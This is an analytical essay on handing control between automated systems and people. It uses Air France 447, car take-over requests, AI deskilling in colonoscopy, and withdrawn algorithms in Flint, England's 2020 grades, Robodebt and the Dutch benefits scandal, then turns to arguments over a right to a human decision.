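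The warnings then became misleading. The pilot flying may have thought the stalled plane was shaking because it was going too fast, in which case raising the nose would have been sensible. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that drove the stall warning, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

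The crew could have done much less, because with the autopilot off, the remaining flight controls still kept the plane practically level in pitch without any input, and only the roll needed correcting. This couldn't have lasted indefinitely, because the engines were set below the power needed for level flight, but all the speed displays were working again within about a minute of failing. BEA also studied earlier flights on which crews had lost their speed readings in the cruise. Those crews hadn't applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, yet none of the known incidents involved a significant departure from the flight path. Pilots usually coped with this hand-back, so one case where they didn't cannot show that keeping control from them would have been safer on average.

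Flight 447 shows how handing control back can fail. The fault that disabled the autopilot also removed the readings the pilots needed to fly the plane themselves. The airline, manufacturer and regulators had assumed that a crew would steady the plane and then diagnose the problem. This crew could not diagnose the problem because they had not steadied the plane. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude. Both had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but they knew the exercise was coming and did not face the many messages that the real failure produced.

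### Take-over requests in cars

Engineers grade the automation of cars from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains that at Level 3, the car does all the driving under specified conditions, but the driver must be ready to act when the car issues a *take-over request*. Drivers can therefore look away from the road, but may have to resume driving at short notice.

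Experimenters usually measure how quickly and how smoothly a driver takes over. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) measures take-over time from the start of the signal until the driver turns the steering wheel by two degrees. It measures quality by the car's greatest acceleration afterwards in any horizontal direction, since a driver who swerves or brakes hard has taken over badly.

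Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take back control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 50 metres in the shorter time and more than 700 in the longer. Drivers would presumably respond faster in an emergency, but the slowest matter most for safety, and an average doesn't show them. A pooled analysis of 129 studies found that response times depend on the warning given, the urgency, the form of the alert and what else the driver is doing.

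Drivers respond later when they get more warning, but they still gain time. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), earlier research found that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the take-over time. A driver given ten seconds' warning instead of four would therefore take over 1.2 to 1.8 seconds later, but would still have more than four extra seconds before reaching the hazard. The car can give this much warning of roadworks it detects well ahead, but not of a sudden sensor failure.

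Drivers who respond quickly don't necessarily take over safely. In that study's simulator, pressing the brake gives the driver full control of speed and steering at once, so someone who has been reading a book can take control before understanding why the alarm sounded. Researchers have found that how well a driver takes over also depends on how much they are looking at and thinking about, and on how well they understand the situation. Alerts that adapt to the driver's mental state have improved performance in experiments.

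In 2026 researchers still regard the timing and quality of handovers from car to driver as significant problems for Level 3 cars. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, where participants expect to be asked to take over. Records from ordinary roads are harder to interpret because many drivers of Level 2 cars take over without being asked, so there is no request from which to time their response.

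### Does relying on AI weaken the fallback?

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer practise. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence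 interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed in ways the data don't show, or the doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The two centres with the largest falls had high detection rates at the start, so their falls could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani,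 a professor of clinical AI, also warning against blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes, not the levels, can be compared with the Polish figures.

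| Examinations in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first. AI had helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. They also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors at any point, so they may never have relied on it.

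Pedersen and colleagues point out that they removed the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. This seems plausible, since three months is a short time for doctors averaging 27 years' experience to lose an ability, but long enough to form the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen. The Polish arrangement is also closer to hand-back, because a pilot or driver normally relies on the machine until it fails, although the Polish doctors knew beforehand that they would be working alone.

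Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring, though none settles the matter. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection, and the accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as a good sign. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the usual detection rate could stay high while doctors became worse at finding the dangerous growths. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality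 measures than those who had trained without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a search of the medical literature, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

In aviation, the better-established finding is that different skills fade at different rates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to stay aware of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are the skills they need when a system suddenly hands back control. Flight 447 is weaker evidence of skill loss than people sometimes think, because its copilots hadn't been trained to fly manually at high altitude.

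How people use AI help may affect their skill more than how often they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, but the study's model linked skill more closely to how much reasoning people still did themselves than to how often they asked for help.

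In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when doctors spend less effort on spotting growths, they may put the effort saved to better use, for example in exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

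*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that practice keeps workers' skills up but lowers output when they are less accurate than the AI. Suppose a bank's program errs on 5 percent of files, while loan officers err on 10 percent with practice and 20 percent without it. If officers decide 500 files a year by themselves to stay in practice, they make about 25 more errors than the program would. If the program then fails and they have to decide another 400 files, the practice prevents about 40 errors. If they have to decide only 200, it prevents about 20, so the practice wasn't worth it on accuracy alone.

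### How good does the person have to be?

Some specialists recommend that people and machines pass a task back and forth, as a driver does with cruise control, partly because this keeps the person in practice. They recommend it only when the two are nearly equal at the task, with the machine perhaps slightly better, because otherwise the work gets worse whenever the weaker one takes over.

This is a sensible rule for routine sharing, but it becomes harder to meet as machines improve. The gap between people and machines grows further if people do less of the work and lose skill. Even a hospital that kept its doctors in practice could find that its AI had become much better than they were.

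In an emergency, designers should compare what the person can do at the moment of hand-over with what the still-working parts of the machine can do, because average skill in normal conditions is a poor guide to either. A driver may be worse than the car on a clear motorway but much better than the same car with a blinded camera. However, an excellent driver who has just looked up from a film may do worse for the first few seconds than a simple program that brakes gently and stays in lane.

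### Alternatives to hand-back

Instead of handing back control, a system can often *stop in a safe state*. A program that can't read a scan can leave the diagnosis blank, and a car can pull over. Under the engineers' grading, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a driver's help. Even a car that issues take-over requests needs this ability, since some drivers won't respond in time. But stopping in a fast lane may be dangerous, and a plane can't stop in flight.

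A *simpler backup* can keep things steady while people find out what is wrong. Flight 447 had a partial backup in the controls that held its pitch, but the pilot's own movements overrode them. *IRIS* (2026) describes a more elaborate backup for software that calculates how materials change structure. When an automatic check fails, the software first tries a stored rule. If no rule applies, a language model chooses a remedy from a fixed menu and another check follows, with a person as the last resort. In a replay of 53 failures, this resolved 52 percent correctly without a person and accepted no wrong results. People still had to handle many of the rest, but a calculation can wait until someone is available.

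Delay has the fewest drawbacks when waiting does little harm. It also allows time to refer the case to a rested specialist, who may judge better than whoever is on duty. The specialist needs time and a clear account of what has happened. The captain of Flight 447 had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he returned to a noisy cockpit in a falling plane, with two colleagues who couldn't explain how they had lost control. He needed to question them to diagnose the stall, but there was no time.

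### When hand-back makes sense

Handing control back works best when the person has time, has recently practised the task unaided, can see what went wrong and can do better than the available backup. A radiologist who receives a blurred scan that a program has rejected may well have all four advantages, and can order another scan if the image is useless. The pilots of Flight 447 were qualified, but they had seconds to act, no high-altitude practice and unreliable readings. The captain's experience couldn't make up for the missing information because there was no time to get it.

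Designers can often give the person more time by issuing the alarm earlier or having a backup hold the system steady. They can also show the cause of a failure as well as its effects. It is harder to establish whether the person is ready, because people usually know when a test is coming. BEA criticised simulator training because crews who expect a failure don't experience the shock of a real one. An airline or hospital would learn more by switching the automation off without notice, in a simulator or on recorded cases where nobody can get hurt, and measuring how well people perform in the first minute.

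## When an algorithm proves faulty or biased, should people take the decisions back?

*Withdrawal* means dropping an algorithm and returning a whole class of decisions to people. An institution that does this may live with the result for years, whereas a pilot who takes over from an autopilot can switch it on again once the fault has passed. Flint, Michigan, is an unusually well-documented example of the harm withdrawal can do, although the algorithm the city dropped was working well.

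### Lead pipes in Flint

In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the local river to save money. Officials failed to treat the water properly, and it corroded the pipes and carried lead into people's homes. The city then had to replace the lead pipes connecting homes to the mains, but its records were so poor that nobody knew which homes had them. Digging up a single pipe to check cost thousands of dollars.

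*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the model the researchers built to guide the crews. It estimated the chance that a home's pipe was hazardous from facts such as the home's age, value and location, and the researchers updated it with results from new digs. Given one hazardous pipe and one safe pipe, each chosen at random, it rated the hazardous one riskier about 92 percent of the time.

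By the end of 2017, crews had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228, about 70 percent, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over as contractor and did not use the model's predictions. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews working in every ward, and later at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents were asking why the city had done their neighbour's house and not theirs. By mid-December the crews had inspected 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15 percent.

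Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, work out what this meant for costs. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace, so with a hit rate of r,

cost per hazardous pipe replaced = 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

At 70 percent this comes to about $6,300, and at 15 percent to $22,000.

Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because the earlier crews had already worked through many of the likeliest homes, but plenty of likely homes remained. Between January and August 2018, crews found lead in 156 of the 163 digs they made in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead. In the Second Ward they made 1,220 digs and found lead in 46. The city was unintentionally testing the model by digging at hundreds of homes that it ranked as low priority. In four of the five precincts where crews dug most, they found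 lead in a smaller share of digs than the model had predicted, and in the other the share matched the prediction.

The final totals make the 2018 results look even worse. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews eventually dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead pipes and cut off another 1,380. Excluding the work done up to 2017, roughly a quarter of the remaining addresses had lead, so the city would probably have found more in 2018 by choosing homes at random.

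Residents and campaigners were already suing the city over its water. After the parties amended their settlement in February 2019, Flint had to dig at the homes on a priority list from the model before going anywhere else, with few exceptions (NRDC, *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, 2019). Hit rates then nearly returned to their earlier level. Webb and colleagues are judging their own model here, but the dig results are public. The model couldn't fix the city's other problems, and in 2024 a federal court held Flint in contempt for missing its deadlines (NRDC, *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*).

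Crews inspected the last pipe in the summer of 2026. By then they had dug at nearly every home, so residents got the certainty that Weaver had wanted for them. AECOM's project manager had said that people wouldn't trust a computer's prediction that their pipes were safe, which seems reasonable when the risk is lead. But the city could have promised to dig everywhere and still started with the homes most likely to have lead pipes. Dropping the model mostly changed the order of the work, which harmed the families who lived with lead pipes for longer as a result.

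### England's 2020 grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its A levels, the exams on which most university places depend. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) explains what replaced them. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. An algorithm designed with the exams regulator, Ofqual, then kept the teachers' ranking but changed how many pupils got each grade, to fit the school's past results and the current pupils' earlier attainment. An outstanding history pupil could lose an A because hardly anyone at the school had ever got one in the subject.

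Where fewer than five pupils took a subject, the statistics were too weak, so the teachers' grades stood. For groups of five to 15, the algorithm combined the statistics with the teachers' grades.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered the teacher's grade for 39 percent of entries and raised it for about 2 percent, and one candidate in ten had lost at least three grades in total. After four days of protest, Ofqual gave everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, which was nearly always the teacher's.

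Top grades then jumped. The national figures for 2019 and for the final grades come from Whieldon's *Top results at A-level almost double under new system* (2020), those for the algorithm from Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020), and those for types of school from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

| Share of entries graded A or A* | 2019 exams | Algorithm, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
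|---|---|---|---|
| All of England | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Independent (fee-paying) schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| State comprehensives | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Independent schools gained the most at grade A compared with 2019, about 17 points. But nearly a third of that gain came from the algorithm, partly because these schools have many small classes, where teachers' grades stood. The switch to teachers' grades added 11.7 points at independent schools, slightly more than the 10.6 it added at comprehensives. At grade C and above, the switch helped further education colleges far more than independent schools, where most pupils already had a C.

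The evidence on richer and poorer pupils is similarly mixed. Anders, Macmillan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 300 young people, originally sampled from state schools. After allowing for background and earlier results, they found that those with a graduate parent were 15 percentage points more likely to report that their teacher's grade was higher than the algorithm's. They found no such difference for pupils on free school meals. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020), which used Ofqual's data on nearly all pupils, found no systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils in either set of grades, though the algorithm's grades stayed closer to the pattern of earlier years. FE News' *Parents pressure teachers over grades* reports that more disadvantaged students than ever won places at selective universities after the switch. But EPI's *Understanding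 educational inequalities in 2020* (2022) reports that pupils taking applied general qualifications, a more vocational alternative to A levels, ended up one grade behind similar A-level pupils.

The teachers' grades were too generous overall. Ofqual had warned on results day that using them without adjustment would give "implausibly high" national results, with 37.7 percent at A or above, FE Week reported. Noden and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the teacher's grade or the algorithm's was closer to what a particular pupil would have got in the exam.

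The grading algorithm was abandoned because people didn't trust it. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation noted that all four UK nations had used such algorithms and then abandoned them. It thought a key cause was the belief that poorer pupils had lost out, although the regulators' own checks showed that gaps between groups hadn't widened. Those checks compared averages, which were unlikely to reassure a pupil whose grade was three below her teacher's estimate. Few people had looked at individual results before release, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with unusual ones.

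### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Two other withdrawals were plainly right. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The program took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then earned nothing from January to June and claimed a benefit. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$13,000 while on the benefit and not declared it. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the method assumes stable earnings, which many students and part-time workers don't have.

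Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

Robodebt's program did the sums correctly. The fault lay in the policy of treating an average as proof of a debt, which had no basis in law. Clerks applying the same policy by hand would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Automation made this worse by removing a check. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records only prompted staff to review selected files by hand (barnoldlaw, 2023).

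Other checks failed because people got around them. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme.

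The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more human judgement. The tax authority used a risk model to select claims for checking, and the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed each selected claim but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no explanation of why the model had scored it as risky. Under a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, parents who had made a small mistake often had to repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

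Here the algorithm was biased, and the tax authority had no good reason to keep it. But officials also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud, and people had made and upheld the all-or-nothing rule. If the same officials had gone back to selecting claims themselves under the same rule, much of the harm would have continued.

### The case for automatic withdrawal

Robodebt ran for about three years after the public criticism began, and a rule that automatically stopped faulty systems might have spared many people a false debt. The main reason to want such a rule is that a program's mistake can affect far more people than one person's. If one of a bank's 50 loan officers misreads a rule, the mistake affects about 2 percent of applicants, and a colleague may notice that his decisions look odd. The same mistake in the bank's program affects every applicant, and it is harder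 to notice because there are no differing decisions to compare.

The people affected are also badly placed to stop it. Someone who gets a demand for money may not know that a program produced it, let alone how. Staff may be unable to help. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, criticised a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the assessors aren't allowed to correct it, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

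An agency also has little reason to look for errors that bring in money. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* describes MiDAS, the computer system Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. By 2015 it had flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, about 85 percent of them wrongly. Because state law imposes heavy penalties for fraud, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. An automatic rule takes the choice away from the agency, but only if someone else decides when the rule's condition has been met. A rule that relied on officials to report faults in their own scheme would not have stopped Robodebt.

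### The human baseline

MiDAS is also one of the better arguments for the other side. When people made decisions with the system's help during the same period, about 44 percent of their fraud findings were false. If staff had made all 40,195 accusations at that rate, they would have wrongly accused about 17,700 people instead of about 34,000. That would have been a large improvement, but still a disgrace. The comparison is rough because the staff may have had easier or harder cases. Michigan needed a higher standard of proof for fraud, whether people or software made the decision.

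Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* is a satire set in a world where algorithms make the decisions. Somebody proposes handing those decisions to humans, who would first have to meet the standards we now set for machines, and the humans do poorly. When pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their first and second judgements was only 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1. People also invent reasons for their choices afterwards, so asking them to explain a decision may not reveal how they made it. The satire works well against the assumption that human judgement is the safe default. It is less useful for deciding whether to withdraw a faulty algorithm, because it compares people with algorithms that work.

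Human bias is also harder to measure. An auditor could test the Dutch model by submitting the same claim twice and changing only the nationality. The same test wouldn't work on an official, who may remember the first claim. Researchers can send matched files to different officials, but this takes many officials and shows only an average, and officials who know about the test may behave better than usual. Scandals about biased algorithms may therefore be more common partly because the bias is easier to prove. An institution that drops every method it can show to be biased will tend to end up with methods it can't test. In England, Ofqual could warn of overall grade inflation even before the switch to teachers' grades, but it took much longer to examine whether teachers had favoured some pupils.

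A faulty program can also be easier to correct than the habits of officials. The Dutch tax authority could have deleted nationality from its model in an afternoon, whereas persuading hundreds of officials to stop considering it might take years. The authority would still have had to test the changed model, because a model can often infer nationality from other facts, such as where someone lives. Changing the code could not have fixed Robodebt, because its flaw, income averaging, was the basis of the scheme.

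### Prejudice against machines

In *Robophobia* (2022), the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people drop algorithms too readily, tolerating enormous risks from other people but almost none from machines. One fatal crash can turn the public against self-driving cars, while deaths caused by human drivers are so common that they seldom make the news. Woods considers this a harmful bias because it leads us to choose people over machines that perform better. If he is right, a policy of automatically withdrawing faulty algorithms would enforce that bias, since hospitals don't replace all their doctors when one makes a terrible mistake.

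People sometimes judge machines more harshly than humans, and Flint looks like a good example, given how sure AECOM's manager was that residents wouldn't trust a model. But the Greek teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues corrected an overly harsh mark less when they believed an AI had given it. Calling this harsher judgement a prejudice also assumes that the person and the machine are doing the same job, so that only their error rates matter.

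In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi reject what they call the "awful human" argument, that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They argue that a machine relies on what can be put into numbers and tends to leave out the rest, which changes the decision itself rather than just removing some of the human bias from it.

An exam measures how well a pupil answers the questions, whereas England's grading algorithm estimated what grade a pupil of her rank at her school would normally get. Both might produce the right share of A grades, but only the exam lets her affect her grade on the day, so her anger at the algorithm was not necessarily robophobia. Robodebt similarly replaced the question of whether the department had overpaid someone with the question of whether that person could explain a gap between two figures.

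Their argument shows that an accuracy figure can't settle every case for withdrawing an algorithm, but it doesn't show that people decide better. England's teachers were also guessing how pupils would have done in an exam, and a pupil whose teacher had underrated her had no more chance to prove her ability than one whose school had a poor record. The objection hardly applies in Flint, because whether a pipe contains lead is a question of fact, and hearing more of the resident's story wouldn't help to answer it.

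### Suspend, compare, then decide

Under a more cautious rule than automatic withdrawal, an institution would suspend a suspect algorithm, compare its performance with that of human decision makers, and only then repair it, replace it or return the decisions to people.

A single error can't be the reason to take decisions back from an algorithm, since every system makes some. Suppose that 10 percent of the fraud accusations made by staff at a benefits agency are false, and a program takes over the work. Each month an outside auditor investigates a random 200 of the program's accusations, and the agency must suspend the program if more than 30 are false. A program that errs as rarely as the staff would exceed this limit about once in a hundred months. If 25 percent of its accusations were false, it would almost certainly be suspended after the first audit. At 15 percent, it would exceed the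 limit in nearly half of the months, so even a moderately worse program would soon be suspended. The law professor Aziz Huq also wants audits, to secure people a well-calibrated machine decision. The auditor should come from outside the agency and must investigate more thoroughly than the staff usually do, or the audit will repeat their mistakes.

Suspension should stop the harm, which may require more than switching off the program. In Australia it would have meant pausing the collection of existing debts as well as raising no new ones. The program can keep running in the background, without its answers taking effect, so that the auditor can compare them with the human decisions.

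Flint could have compared the two methods by sending crews to 50 homes chosen by the model and 50 chosen by AECOM. With hit rates anywhere near 70 percent for the model and 15 percent for AECOM, the difference would have been clear within weeks. The city dug at more than 10,000 properties without making this comparison.

Robodebt shows that legality has to come before accuracy. An unlawful scheme should end whether an algorithm or people run it, even if both would make just as many mistakes. A comparison of the Dutch model with human officials would have had to include the officials' own use of nationality. The agency would also have needed to change the repayment rule, a problem that comparing error rates would not have revealed.

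The rule works least well for the 2020 grades. There was no human baseline, because nobody would ever learn the correct grades, and there was no time for a suspension, because universities were already filling their places. Ofqual had only bad options once the algorithm had lost public confidence, but it had better ones earlier in the summer. Noden and colleagues' figures imply that about 25,000 candidates received results that were, in total, at least three grades below their teachers' estimates. Ofqual had the teachers' grades well before results day, so it could have identified these candidates and asked people to review their cases before releasing the results.

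## Are there decisions a person must make however accurate the machine is?

An audit can show whether a computer program or a benefits office makes fewer mistakes, but some people would object to the program even if it made fewer. We can test whether an objection depends on accuracy by supposing that the program makes fewer mistakes than any available person, for every group of people it deals with. The complaint that it misses facts a caseworker would notice then loses its force, because the caseworker would miss more. But people could still complain that nobody answers for the mistake when the program wrongly stops someone's money.

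Accuracy is a reason to keep a human decision maker only while people are better at the task. The other reasons could hold permanently, but anyone who relies on them has to accept some avoidable mistakes.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq looked for an argument that would entitle people to a human decision when the state gives them a benefit or restricts their freedom, and concluded that none was good enough. Since people design every program, Huq takes the right to mean that a person exercises judgement after the program has classified someone. The hardest case for Huq's conclusion is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman. The state refused her housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

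The first possible ground for requiring a person to decide is *accuracy across the whole population*. No one has a legal right to a correct result, only to a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low. Huq thinks machines usually make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do, so accuracy is a reason to use the machine. The machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race, but so may human officials' errors, and the officials may make more of them.

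The second ground is *participation*. Some people want to take part in a decision about themselves whether or not it changes the result. *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion*, an article on human oversight in European law, describes the human encounter as something people consider essential to feeling heard. Huq replies that it can be humiliating to have an overworked stranger air your failings and rank you in a few minutes, and that an impersonal machine might be easier to bear. Huq suspects that the wish for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share.

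Taking part also lets people give reasons and supply facts, as Taylor could have done. Huq replies mainly that human reviewers introduce errors as well as remove them. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. Restricting review to people who have lost doesn't solve the problem, because undeserving applicants will also appeal, and wealth or education may determine who appeals. If the program lacks a relevant fact, Huq would rather improve the program for everyone than correct one case at a time. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a reviewer has no use for new ones.

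These replies are weaker in Taylor's own case. The check was wrong about her, and she had no unusual circumstance to plead. A fixed list of relevant facts does not help if the entries are false, and a better model would still use the false entries. Much of Huq's evidence on overrides comes from officials who disagreed with a prediction, and judging a prediction is harder than checking whether a record is correct. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, who could look at the original records, often resisted scores that a database fault had distorted. This supports a right to have mistakes in one's file corrected, but the argument still rests on accuracy, and a machine might eventually do the checking.

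The third ground is that the state owes people reasoned and individual judgement. Huq points out that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. A program has reasons behind it, which people supplied when they chose its aim and data. Relying on generalisations is not always wrong either. Seat-belt laws rest on population statistics, and careful drivers must obey them too.

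Huq takes the objection more seriously when the state is establishing what someone did. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90 percent of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, and a friend walking past sees that it is. Both have good reason to believe it is blue, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. A court that fined people because 90 percent of those like them had cheated would be in the owner's position. It would fine honest people too, so its fines would give nobody a reason to be honest.

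Huq answers that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's, and that governments mostly use these programs for prediction. The first answer is unconvincing, because an honest person who is fined has her own complaint, that nothing she did could have made a difference. But she would have the same complaint against a human judge who relied on the percentage.

The last ground is *wider social effects*. Human decisions are slow and expensive, which limits how often the state uses its powers. An army that needs a person to approve each drone strike may carry out fewer. Programs may also give more power to whoever holds the data, and make it harder for the law to develop gradually through individual cases. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals could do much about them by each choosing whether to ask for a human decision. Regulators could deal with the concentration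 of power more directly by breaking it up.

### A right to a good machine

Huq suggests a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* instead. "Well-calibrated" here covers accurate probabilities, sound training data, performance that meets common industry standards, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. Taylor would have a claim if the system that classified her was bad, but not merely because it was wrong about her. Huq would therefore prioritise spending on tests of whole systems over individual reviews, and cites Flint's return to human judgement as a warning.

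Huq allows exceptions. He thinks a machine shouldn't decide when there is too little data or nothing measurable for it to predict, and critics say a teacher's contribution to pupils' progress is such a case. He also thinks a machine shouldn't make morally charged judgements, which he sees as part of many civil and criminal trials.

The second exception may cover more than Huq intends. Huq counts bail among the predictive decisions that suit a machine, but Tasioulas (2023), in the lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that treating bail as a prediction changes the question to fit the tool. Besides the risk of misconduct, a judge deciding bail normally weighs the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. Huq's description is accurate where judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, as in the mid-Atlantic city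 that Angelova and colleagues studied. Elsewhere, bail might be a moral judgement that Huq's exception would keep for people.

The exception also depends on what machines can't do. Huq wrote in 2020 about programs that predict a single quantity, and saw no prospect of their handling ethical questions. Today's language models can set out the competing considerations in a new case and argue for a conclusion. That doesn't make their moral judgement good, but anyone who wants to keep such decisions for people permanently needs a reason that would still hold if machines improved.

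### Being judged as an individual

*Individual justice* may require a human decision maker. This is the idea that officials should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalising from others. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces it to Aristotle's remark that some matters of human behaviour can't be settled rightly in general terms. Binns argues that no predictive model can provide individual justice, because a model treats everyone with the same recorded features alike.

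A lender that knows only an applicant's income and job puts her in a large group. If it knows 500 facts about her, nobody else may match her exactly, but its program still scores her by what happened to people who resembled her. According to Binns, a human in the loop may be able to serve individual justice by looking at information outside the model and considering mitigating circumstances in a way the model can't.

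An obvious reply to Binns is that people generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, many defendants are already judged by something close to a rule. This doesn't quite refute Binns, because a rule that matches most of a judge's decisions may fail in the unusual cases where the judge departed from habit.

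Individual attention can also conflict with another of Aristotle's principles, that like cases deserve like treatment. Tasioulas cites figures from the book *Noise* on American asylum judges, one of whom admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. The judges may have seen different kinds of applicant, but a gap that large makes it hard to believe that each applicant got the decision they deserved. Some may have had a full hearing and still lost mainly because they were assigned the stricter judge.

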